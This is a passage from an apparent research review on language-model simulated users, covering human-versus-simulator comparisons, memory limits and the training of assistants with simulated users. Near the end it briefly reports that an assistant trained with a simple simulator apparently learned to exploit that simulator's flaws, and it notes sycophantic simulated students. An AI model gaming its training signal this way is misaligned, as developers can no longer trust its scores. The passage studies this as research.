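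Giving a simulated user a false belief at the start is unlikely to fix this, because language models give up such beliefs too easily. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) told seven models to play students who had given a particular wrong answer, and then gave them feedback. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the right answer 91% of the time when the feedback addressed the student's actual mistake, 89% when it addressed a different mistake, and 73% when it said only that the answer was wrong. An assistant practising with this student would have little reason to find out what the student had misunderstood.

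Do and colleagues further trained models on examples in which students changed their minds only when the feedback addressed their mistake, and this made some models much more selective. A similar method might produce a simulated customer who keeps believing in a 50-dollar fee until the assistant corrects that figure. To make the false beliefs realistic, a developer would still need to know which facts people misremember and what they believe instead.

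## Comparisons of simulated and real users in whole conversations

The listeners in Leong and colleagues' experiment only answered questions about what they had heard. In a conversation with an assistant, people also choose what to mention, whether to argue and when to give up, and any of these choices can change the result. Several research teams have replaced simulated users with real people and found large differences. None of them isolated the effect of memory, though a study of medical advice found a large loss at a point where forgetting could have contributed.

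### People in place of the simulated customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks. Three people attempted each task with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The same assistant then served 31 simulated customers, each running on a different language model. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

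To measure how closely simulated customers resemble real ones, Zhou and colleagues average six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour and come from comparing rates:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the rate for people. For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives 100 × 2/30, or about 7. Equal rates give 100. The table shows the scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of the 31. The scores for people come from comparing separate groups of participants with one another.

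| Score | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Doubts, questions and objections | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | The assistant's success rates on easy and hard tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 |
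| Ratings | Opinions of the same conversations | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 42% of the difference between 92.7 and 76.0, and ratings account for another 23%. No part of the index measures what a customer remembers, so a simulator could score 100 and still recall every word of the conversation.

The experiment also gave people little opportunity to forget. The task instructions stayed in a panel beside the chat, where people could reread them at any time. Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-5 check, among other things, whether each person had followed the instructions and avoided making up facts, and they kept only the conversations that passed. Someone who forgot half of the task or misremembered an order number could easily have failed, so the remaining conversations may contain less forgetting than actually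 occurred.

The success rates are based on τ-bench's automatic score, which people often disagreed with. They judged the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, using 18 of the retail tasks and GPT-4o as the assistant. They first ran every retail task five times with a simulated customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%.

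These averages are close, but the results for individual levels of difficulty are not. On the tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. Where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0% with people. Seshadri and colleagues summarise such gaps as a calibration error:

Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For the US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

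Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. An assistant that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the average over all retail tasks was 67.8%, so repeating the simulated runs would be expected to raise the 60% figure. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

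### Cooperation, disclosure and patience

Zhou and colleagues describe a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The simulated customer finished in three turns and the person in eight. In an airline task where the assistant pulled up the wrong booking, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help. A customer who volunteers details and stays friendly makes the assistant's job easier, regardless of how much the customer remembers.

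One way to make simulated users less helpful is to train them on what real users write. *Flipping the Dialogue* did this with about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, training a model called UserLM-8B to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The researchers then used it to simulate 650 conversations about 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 57.4% in these conversations, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user.

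*Flipping the Dialogue* also reports several differences between the two simulated users that could explain the drop:

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task's information revealed | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| Rate of repeating required information | 9.4% | 54.3% |
| Rate of adding new demands | 1.1% | 43.8% |
| Range of conversation lengths, in turns | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |

Some of the new demands made the task harder, such as a ban on Python's built-in functions for finding the smallest and largest values. The earlier conversation was part of UserLM-8B's input, so the repetition doesn't mean that it forgot what it had said. No people attempted these 65 tasks, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would score closer to 57.4% or 74.6% with real users.

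The 57.4% figure may be too low. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that UserLM-8B can end a conversation before stating its full request, and they warn that the assistant then appears to fail through no fault of its own. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the assistant succeeded less often with each of the four models trained to imitate people or users, including UserLM-8B, than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the task instructions. UserLM-8B's index was 62.0, well below that of many ordinary models.

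Gul and colleagues trained a successor, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for conveying the whole task and for sounding like a person. Of its conversations, 46.2% met their standards for both, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. But the programs that judged whether it sounded human processed only the user's messages, so they could not detect whether the user had forgotten something the assistant said.

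Patience is easier to test, because researchers can make the assistant annoying. For ConvApparel, Google Research collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes. The researchers secretly sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords and dwelt on irrelevant details. People reported much more frustration with it than with the good one, an average of 0.16 compared with 0.06.

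In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), a simulated shopper that had only a prompt stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant, even though the prompt told it to quit if it became too annoyed. Simulators that learned from real conversations adapted better, even when all those conversations were with the good assistant. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the shoppers' behaviour, since the conversations averaged fewer than four turns.

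Google Research also trained a program to recognise simulated conversations. On average, it gave them a 0.4% probability of being human. A much simpler program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so writing style was nearly enough to identify the simulators. The ConvApparel experiment did not measure unrealistic knowledge, and Google Research's warning about it comes from earlier research. The experiment also did not include an assistant that talked too much or repeated itself, which would have been more relevant to memory and attention.

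Instructions to behave more like a person have had mixed results here too. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and become frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, this reduced the share of its messages that were polite from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

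Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly and changed nothing else. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, though with five runs per task some would have moved anyway. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for one group of US participants and rose by 2.4 for another. A researcher who added a memory limit and saw a change of this size would need to check that the new prompt hadn't also changed how polite the simulator was.

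### Looking for signs of forgetting

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to decide who was at fault. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers, and the assistant alone for 24.5% and 48.9%. A developer who relied on the simulated conversations would therefore spend too much time fixing the assistant's errors and too little helping it handle confused or incomplete requests.

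Forgetting could be one reason people were at fault more often, but Seshadri and colleagues did not separate it from misunderstanding or from following only part of the instructions. Their error counts offer an indirect check. If people often forgot part of what they wanted, the assistant should have left out required actions more often with them than with simulated customers. It left out a required action in 17.8% of conversations with simulated customers and 18.5% of those with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, so forgotten requests can't account for much of the difference in this group.

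The rate was higher, at 23.0%, for Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. For them, the assistant also took the right action with the wrong details more often, in 39.0% of conversations compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. Either a customer misremembering an item or the assistant misreading the customer's message could cause such an error.

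The assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The difference in success remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Giving every simulated user the same memory limit would not reproduce this difference.

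The results by age also don't look like a simple effect of memory. Among speakers of Standard American English, success was slightly higher for people aged 55 and over (52.1%) than for those aged 18 to 34 (49.2%). Among speakers of African American Vernacular English, it was lower for the older group (33.4%) than for the younger group (41.0%), but the older group had only 22 people. Young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

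### Ranking assistants without a memory limit

A simulator can be unrealistic in many ways and still help a developer choose between assistants. For SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, to solve a mathematics problem or write a document, and rate the assistant afterwards. They then simulated the same conversations with GPT-4o as the user and had GPT-4o rate them as well.

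For each task, the researchers sorted the ratings into 27 groups, such as those for one assistant on problems of one difficulty, and averaged the ratings in each group. They then checked whether the averages from people and from the simulation put the groups in the same order. With an ordinary prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. When the simulator also received a profile of the person it was imitating, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

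The simulated users could see the whole conversation, so this improvement did not come from limiting memory. In mathematics, the best profile described how the person interacted, including how long their messages were and how they asked for clarification, but not what they knew. People wrote about 16 words per message, while the ordinary simulator wrote about 90.

The judge model may also cause part of the remaining disagreement. When it rated the conversations with real people, its ratings correlated with the people's own ratings at 0.83 for mathematics and 0.89 for documents. In mathematics, replacing the person with a simulated one therefore made the ranking only a little less accurate.

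These correlations may overstate how well the simulator would work with a new assistant. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator had to reproduce, so the profile could contain clues about how well that conversation had gone. Ranking assistants well is also weak evidence that a simulator can predict individual users' results. In about a third of 34 pairs of people who worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one person reached the right answer.

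People gave their ratings right after the conversation, and nobody tested later what they had learned or remembered. SimulatorArena is therefore good evidence that a simulator with a perfect memory can predict satisfaction, but not that it can identify the assistant whose explanations people remember best.

An even cruder simulator in Zhou and colleagues' results may be good enough for some purposes. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, the assistant's success rates across levels of difficulty matched its rates with human customers as closely as the rates for two groups of people matched each other. Yet Claude's index was only 60.3, because it behaved so differently from people. A developer who needs only the success rates may not need realistic behaviour, but this was the closest match among 31 simulators, so it may be partly luck.

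### Correct medical advice that people did not use

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom on ten invented medical cases. Participants had to name the conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet. The rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

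The models did well when the researchers gave them the full case and asked them the same questions. People who used these models did much worse. They were no better than people without the models at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

| | Relevant condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Model's messages to a person | 65.7–73.2% | – |
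| Person's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Simulated patient's final answer | 60.7% | 57.3% |

About 26 points of the drop in the first column occurred before the model had named a relevant condition. Incomplete information explains at least some of this. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of these. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

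At least another 34 points were lost because people left a relevant condition out of their answers after the model had named it. They may have forgotten it or skimmed past it, as the eye-tracking studies suggest people often do with long responses. But they may also have read it, remembered it and decided it was wrong.

The numbers fit that last explanation quite well. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions in a conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. Suppose each conversation that mentioned a relevant condition mentioned only one, and people chose at random from what the model had suggested. They would keep it 1.33/2.21, or 60%, of the time, and about

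0.69 × 0.60 ≈ 41%

of final answers would include it. The true figure was lower still, but simply not knowing which suggestion to trust could account for most of the loss.

Random forgetting would produce the same numbers. Bean and colleagues could have told the two apart by asking people afterwards which conditions the model had mentioned. The participants could see both questions throughout the conversation, so they at least knew what to look for.

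Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told GPT-4o it had no medical knowledge, gave it the case and the questions, and had it consult the same three models. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the models did alone. They could repeat the symptoms accurately from the case description, still had the model's whole answer when they chose, and could draw on GPT-4o's medical knowledge despite the instruction. Any of these advantages could explain why they did better than people.

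The simulated patients also varied too little. Bean and colleagues ran each combination of case and model ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never. The simulations also poorly predicted which cases people would find difficult. On choosing what to do, two cases that differed by 10 points in the simulation differed by only two or three points among people. On naming a condition, the simulated and human results were unrelated. A memory limit that only lowered the average would not fix this, just as flipping simulated pupils' answers at random did not show which questions real pupils found hard.

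The models in this experiment date from 2024. Current ones may ask better questions and give clearer explanations, which could reduce the losses at both stages but would not make the simulated patients more like people.

### An experiment that would isolate memory

To find out how much memory matters, a researcher would have to change what people can look back at and keep everything else the same. One possible design uses an invented shop with invented rules, so nobody can know the answers beforehand. The assistant already has the customer's details, so people who volunteer little are not at a disadvantage. Over several messages, it explains a restocking fee, a deadline and some less important rules. At the end, the customer decides whether to return an item, and must take both the fee and the deadline into account to decide correctly.

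The researcher assigns people at random to one of two chat windows. In one, the earlier messages stay on the screen. In the other, each message disappears when the customer moves on to the next. Half of the people in each group get an assistant that states the fee and deadline once, and half get one that also restates them just before the decision. The effect of interest is

(Rₕ − Oₕ) − (Rᵥ − Oᵥ)

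where R is the success rate with the assistant that restates the facts, O is the rate with the one that states them once, and h and v stand for hidden and visible messages. If restating raises success from 50% to 70% when messages disappear, but only from 73% to 78% when they stay, the effect is 20 − 5, or 15 points. Because of the random assignment, differences in patience, knowledge or writing style should average out.

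People might read more carefully when they know that the text will disappear. The researcher could check this by stopping some participants right after the message about the fee and asking them what it said. Those who can't answer probably never took it in. The participants who are stopped would have to be a separate group, because being asked about the fee would suggest to them that it is important. Everyone else would answer the same question after making their decision, so the researcher could distinguish people who forgot the fee from those who remembered it but still chose badly.

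The researcher would then run the same conversations with simulated customers, using the same language model and persona prompt for all of them. One version would keep the full transcript, and another would keep only four notes, as in Wang and colleagues' Compactor. A third would keep the transcript but have enough of its correct decisions reversed at random to match people's average. If the version with notes predicted the benefit of restating the facts better than the other two, that would be good evidence for a memory limit, though perhaps only for the window where messages disappear. The simulator should also lose the same facts as people do, and the simulators that Leong and colleagues tested fell short of this.

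The experiment would need about 3,100 people, or 784 in each of the four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 10 percentage points. This assumes that each person has one conversation and that success rates are near 50%, which makes the standard error of the effect about 1/√n, where n is the number of people per group. With 451 people in total, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, the effect would have to be about 26 points for the same chance of detection.

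## Using simulated users to choose explanations and train assistants

A developer can use simulated users to pick the best of several texts before anyone reads them. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether a memory limit improves these choices and found a clear improvement for one model. There is less evidence on training. Researchers have trained assistants with more realistic simulated users and then tested those assistants on people, but they did not limit the simulated users' memory.

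### Which biography people remember

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write ten biographies of fictional people, each with ten multiple-choice questions. Every biography came in four versions with the same questions and answers:

- **Simple:** the text is at a middle-school reading level.
- **Advanced:** the vocabulary and sentences are harder.
- **Redundant:** each fact that a question asks about appears twice.
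- **Distracting:** the text includes extra details that no question asks about.

This produced 40 documents. Each of 100 people read one for three minutes, then answered the ten questions without the text. Language models took the same test with each of the three prompts from the earlier memory tests and with the Compactor, which makes a model answer from four notes.

To see whether a simulator could pick the more memorable text, Wang and colleagues drew two of the 40 documents at random and compared the average scores. The scores in this example are invented:

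| | Beekeeper, redundant version | Pilot, distracting version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 65% |
| Model with the full text | 100% | 100% |
| Model with four notes | 74% | 69% |

People remembered the beekeeper's biography better. The model with four notes also did better on it, which counts as a match even though the model underestimated the difference. The model with the full text did equally well on both biographies. The software breaks such ties at random, so that model matches people half the time. Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs and counted the matches.

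The best result came from Llama 3 8B with the Compactor, even though the same combination could not recall a single digit in the earlier tests. It matched people on 64.7% of pairs, 14.7 points better than chance. With only a description of the task, Llama 3 8B had matched them on 46.7%. Other models did not improve consistently with the Compactor.

The 10,000 draws make the result look more certain than it is, because 40 documents form only 780 different pairs. A simulator that ranked the documents at random would typically score about 5.5 points above or below 50%. The gain of 14.7 points is well outside that range, but it is the best of several models' results, which makes it more likely to be partly luck.

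On the other hand, no simulator could have scored close to 100%. Each document had only two or three readers, so one reader with a poor memory could make an easy text look hard. If the documents' true average scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scores of people reading the same document had a standard deviation of 20, even a simulator that ranked the documents perfectly by their true averages would match these readers on only about 71% of pairs. By that standard, 64.7% is quite good.

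A bigger problem for a developer is that the test mostly compared different biographies. Only 60 of the 780 pairs contain two versions of the same biography. But someone writing a refund message has already settled on the facts and needs to know whether to restate them, simplify the wording or cut details. Even with the Compactor, Llama 3 8B did not rank the four kinds of version in the same order of difficulty as people did. Testing this properly would take more readers. With the same standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two versions would require about 63 readers of each.

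### Simulated readers who can say "I do not know"

Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, used a simulated reader to choose science news articles and then checked the result with people. They measure how much a reader learns by asking the same questions before and after reading. Because someone who already knows most of the answers has less left to learn, they divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

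g = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A reader who goes from 40% to 85% has gained 45 of a possible 60 points, so g is 0.75.

In the first experiment, 30 science and engineering students read about 30 research topics. They scored about 80% after reading a news article (which took 168 seconds on average), 75% after a paper's abstract (92 seconds) and 49% after a social media post (36 seconds). Students did not learn significantly different amounts from news articles and abstracts, but they learned more from both than from the posts, so a simulator that only penalised length would have recommended the least effective format.

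The simulated reader works in stages. It answers the questions from what it already knows, reads the text and writes a short account of what it remembers. It then answers again from that account, without the text. The model actually writes two possible accounts and gives each a probability, because readers of the same article remember different things. Soós and colleagues started with a model that simply answered the questions and added the other features one at a time:

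| Simulated reader | Mismatch with people's answers | Error in share correct | Correlation with people's learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 4.95 | 61 points | −0.06 |
| + five personas | 4.90 | 60 points | −0.04 |
| + answers from memory | 4.61 | 53 points | 0.07 |
| + can answer "I do not know" | 0.38 | 40 points | 0.27 |
| + gives a probability for each answer | 0.02 | 33 points | 0.26 |

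The mismatch in the first column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P log(P/Q)

where P is the share of people who were right, wrong or unsure, and Q is the share of simulated readers. It becomes very large when Q is near zero for something people often do. The first three readers could never say "I do not know", so adding that option was bound to reduce the mismatch sharply. The error in the share of correct answers is a fairer guide. The memory limit reduced it by about 8 points, the "I do not know" option by 13 and the probabilities by 7.

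The "I do not know" option may have helped as much as it did only because the article had already been removed, so the memory limit may matter more than it appears to here. A model that can still see the article has little reason to answer "I do not know". To check this, Soós and colleagues would have had to give the option to a reader that still had the text.

They then used the simulated reader to filter training examples for a small news-writing model, keeping articles from which the reader had learned something. People who read the resulting articles had an average g of 0.777, compared with 0.719 for the strongest alternative, a system that wrote articles in several automated steps. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the raw improvement in points was almost the same for both. But in side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the new model's article 87% of the time.

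The simulated readers learned much less than people did (g = 0.378 and 0.330), but the difference between the two systems was close to the difference found in people. The simulator was therefore better at comparing the systems than at predicting how much people would learn. It was also poor at predicting which topics people would learn most about.

This is the most encouraging evidence that a reader with limited memory can improve what people are told, but it doesn't show that the memory limit was responsible. The alternative system had not learned from example articles, so some or all of the benefit could have come from the training rather than the filter. People also knew what to look for because they saw the questions before reading, an advantage that users of an assistant rarely have.

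### Learners that forget nothing

Other simulated learners have no memory limit, and this affects what they can recommend. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, used one to decide which questions are worth asking while studying a textbook. (They are not the team behind KnowSim.) The simulated learner never sees the chapter. It receives a list of questions with answers and takes an exam with the list still in its context window. The value of a question is

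u = ½ (score with only this question − score with none) + ½ (score with all − score with all but this one)

For example, suppose that the learner scores 20% with no questions, 30% with only the question about ionic charge, 50% with the whole list, and 46% with the whole list except that question. The question adds 10 points when used alone and 4 points when added to the rest of the list, so its value is the average, 7 points.

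The learner retains everything on the list, so no item can crowd out another. A second question that covers the same point in different words therefore adds nothing to the second half of the formula. But it could be the most valuable question on the list for a person who might have forgotten the first. The method can find questions that supply missing facts, but it undervalues those that remind a person of a fact.

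Lee and colleagues trained a question-writing model on the most valuable questions. Its questions raised the simulated learner's average exam score to 55.1%, compared with 46.5% for the best prompting method. They also asked people to study a section with three questions, answer related exam problems and rate how useful each question had been. The ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with the simulated values. Questions with high simulated values averaged 3.96 out of 5, while those chosen by two other measures averaged about 3. The simulation can therefore identify questions that people find useful, but Lee and colleagues did not measure what people learned. They acknowledge that the simulation does not capture long-term memory.

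Prior knowledge was a more obvious problem than memory. Without studying anything, the learner scored 61.2% on the sociology exams but only 0.3% on economics. The best questions raised its sociology score by less than four points, so the scores could differ only slightly between good and bad sociology questions.

Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, went from choosing texts to training a tutor. They collected several possible replies to a student's mistake and scored each one as

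λy + (1 − λ)r

where y is the probability that the student's next answer will be correct, according to a model of students, and r is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching. With λ at 0.5, the two count equally. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of replies to favour the one with the higher score. The predicted chance of a correct answer rose to 65%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o as the tutor.

One example shows how the tutor achieved this. A student is working out the profit on strawberries bought at $50 a dozen and sold at $30 per half-dozen. GPT-4o explained that half a dozen cost $25, so the profit on each half-dozen was $5, and asked for the total profit. The trained tutor asked only, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" The predicted chance of a correct reply was 59% after GPT-4o's message and 84% after the trained tutor's.

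A student can divide 50 by 2 without understanding the problem, though such a small step may still be good teaching. The reward depends only on the student's next answer, not on whether the student remembers the method tomorrow. Scarlatos and colleagues don't describe any way for the simulated student to forget. Their data consists of conversations in which people taught students played by GPT-3.5, not real students. They also did not test the tutor on real students, which they call their most significant limitation.

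### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, the simulated user takes part in every conversation that the assistant learns from. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use a typical procedure:

1. The software gives the simulated user a goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. The assistant does not see the goal.
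2. The two talk until the simulated user ends the conversation or each has had five turns.
3. Two judge models read the goal and the whole conversation, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The reward is their average.
4. The software repeats the conversation several times and compares each reward with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the assistant to make the replies in the better conversations more likely, and those in the worse ones less likely.

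The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage,

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the group. If four conversations earn 8, 7, 5 and 4, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.58. The advantages are then 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. If all four earn 8, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from them. This is what happens when a simulated user with perfect recall succeeds whether or not the assistant explains things well.

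Adding a memory limit in the second step, the obvious place for it, may have little effect on training, because the judges in the third step still read everything. The simulated user would write notes after each reply from the assistant, lose the original text and compose its next message from the notes. But the judges could still give full marks to an assistant that buries a restocking fee in a long message, even if the simulated user has forgotten the fee. The limit would lower the reward only if the simulated user made a visible mistake, such as asking about the fee again.

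The reward therefore needs to depend on what the simulated user retains. At the end of the conversation, the software could ask the simulated user to make a decision or answer questions from its notes, then score the result. Having the simulated user rate the assistant, as in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, would be less reliable, because a user who has forgotten the fee may not notice and may give a high rating.

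Forgetting also makes the reward noisier. Suppose that restating the fee raises the chance that the simulated user remembers it from 50% to 60%. If the software compares one conversation of each kind, the one with the restatement scores higher 30% of the time, lower 20% of the time and the same otherwise. Training can still use this difference, but it needs many more conversations than it would if the restatement always scored higher.

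### Assistants trained with different simulated users

To measure how much the choice of simulated user matters, Suh and colleagues trained several copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user. The simplest simulated user was a larger Qwen model instructed to play a user. The second began with a real person's opening message, and the third also received a persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. For the fourth, they trained the same larger model on users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT's models.

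They first tested the assistants on WildBench, which uses 1,024 recorded conversations. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and judge models check it against a list of requirements. The table also shows the scores, out of 100, that the judges gave each assistant when it talked to simulated users.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Score with the same simulated user | Score with the one trained on real messages |
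|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | 60.9 |
| Prompt only | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| + real opening message | 56.6% | 86.8 | 78.2 |
| + personas | 57.7% | 83.8 | 80.3 |
| Trained on real messages | 61.5% | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The scores in the third column rank the four trained assistants in the reverse order of their WildBench results. A developer who tested each assistant only with the simulated user from its training would have picked the worst one. The order is reversed partly because the more realistic simulated users are harder to satisfy. But the assistant trained with the simplest simulated user also lost more than 15 points when tested with the one trained on real messages, as expected if it had learned to exploit its simulator's flaws. Testing with a different simulated user is an easy way to detect this.

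Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants at once. For at least five turns, they saw both assistants' replies and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. They preferred the assistant trained with the prompt-only user to the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with real messages to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the prompt-only one 57.3% of the time.

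So a more realistic simulated user can produce an assistant that people like better, even with the whole conversation in its context window. This is evidence that useful training doesn't require a memory limit, though a limit might still help. Participants chose between replies while both were on the screen, and nobody asked them later what they remembered. Some also complained that the preferred assistant's replies were too long or too literary when they wanted something brief, a fault that the simulated user's realistic writing style had not corrected.

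Training a simulated user on real messages may also teach it some effects of forgetting. People who have lost track of an answer sometimes ask for it again, and a model that imitates their messages will too. But the model can't learn from cases where people forgot something without noticing, because their messages contain no sign of it.

### Stronger simulated users and people who help

Stronger models sometimes work better as simulated users, which may seem odd if limits make simulated users more useful. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on simulated tasks that included booking travel, persuading someone and guessing what a user was thinking of. Assistants trained with GPT-4o as the user generally improved faster and reached higher scores than those trained with the weaker Qwen3-32B, although the difference in the training curves was small.

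But GPT-4o also played the user in the final test, so the assistants trained with it may simply have adapted to its way of talking, as Qian and colleagues themselves suggest. Suh and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on recorded human conversations. Replacing their 14-billion-parameter simulated user with a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised the share of requirements met only from 57.7% to 59.2%, which was not a significant gain. When they trained the simulated users on real messages, however, increasing the size from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the share from 60.7% to 64.8%.

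These results are compatible with the case for human limits. A stronger model may follow its role more closely, answer more consistently and give the assistant a clearer reward. It doesn't need to remember every word to do this, so a developer could use a strong model without giving it access to the transcript.

Qian and colleagues also found that people can be easier partners than simulated users. In one guessing game, an assistant had to identify what the user was thinking of by asking questions. Their 4-billion-parameter assistant succeeded in 61% of games with GPT-4o as the user and 78% with people. GPT-4o tended to answer "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people gave hints, for instance that an event was in the past "but not that far". A more limited user is therefore not always more realistic. The user also only has to remember one thing in this game, so a memory limit would probably make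 the simulated user worse without teaching the assistant anything useful.

### A penalty for length

*CollabLLM* takes the simpler route of leaving the simulated user's memory alone and charging for text. Part of its reward for a conversation is

−min(λ × tokens, 1)

where a token is a word or part of a word and λ sets the size of the penalty. The rest of the reward depends on whether the assistant completed the task and on how engaging a judge model found the conversation. On difficult mathematics problems, the best version of the assistant used about 2,370 tokens per conversation, compared with 3,400 before training, and its accuracy rose from 11% to 16.5%.

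The researchers also tested their assistant with 201 people who were writing documents. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the alternatives, and people spent 10.4% less time. The simulated user was just a model instructed to play one, the kind that had produced no benefit for people in Suh and colleagues' experiment. Suh and colleagues based their user study on this one, but the assistants, rewards and training methods all differed, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results, though the length penalty could have contributed.

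A length penalty treats every token alike, so it discourages an assistant from sending twelve facts when four would do, but also from restating a deadline that the user is about to forget. Restating the deadline can still increase the total reward if it raises the task score by more than the penalty, but this never happens with a simulated user that forgets nothing. Whether this matters to people depends on how much they forget, which the satisfaction ratings and times do not measure.

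### A training experiment with delayed recall

None of these studies trained an assistant with a memory-limited simulator and then tested it on people. Soós and colleagues came closest, but they used their simulated reader to filter examples, had no matching reader with unlimited memory and tested people straight after reading. An experiment that filled the gap would train three copies of one assistant to explain the rules of invented services, such as the fees, deadlines and exceptions of a repair plan:

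| Assistant | What the simulated customer keeps | Penalty for length |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | The whole transcript | None |
| Notes | Four notes of at most 15 words | None |
| Full memory, short replies | The whole transcript | Enough to match the length of the notes assistant's replies |

The language model, persona prompts, goals and number of training conversations would be the same for all three assistants. After each conversation, the simulated customer would answer questions about the plan using only what it had kept in memory, and the share of correct answers would be the assistant's reward. The assistant would never see the questions. The third assistant is included because a memory limit could help merely by making replies shorter.

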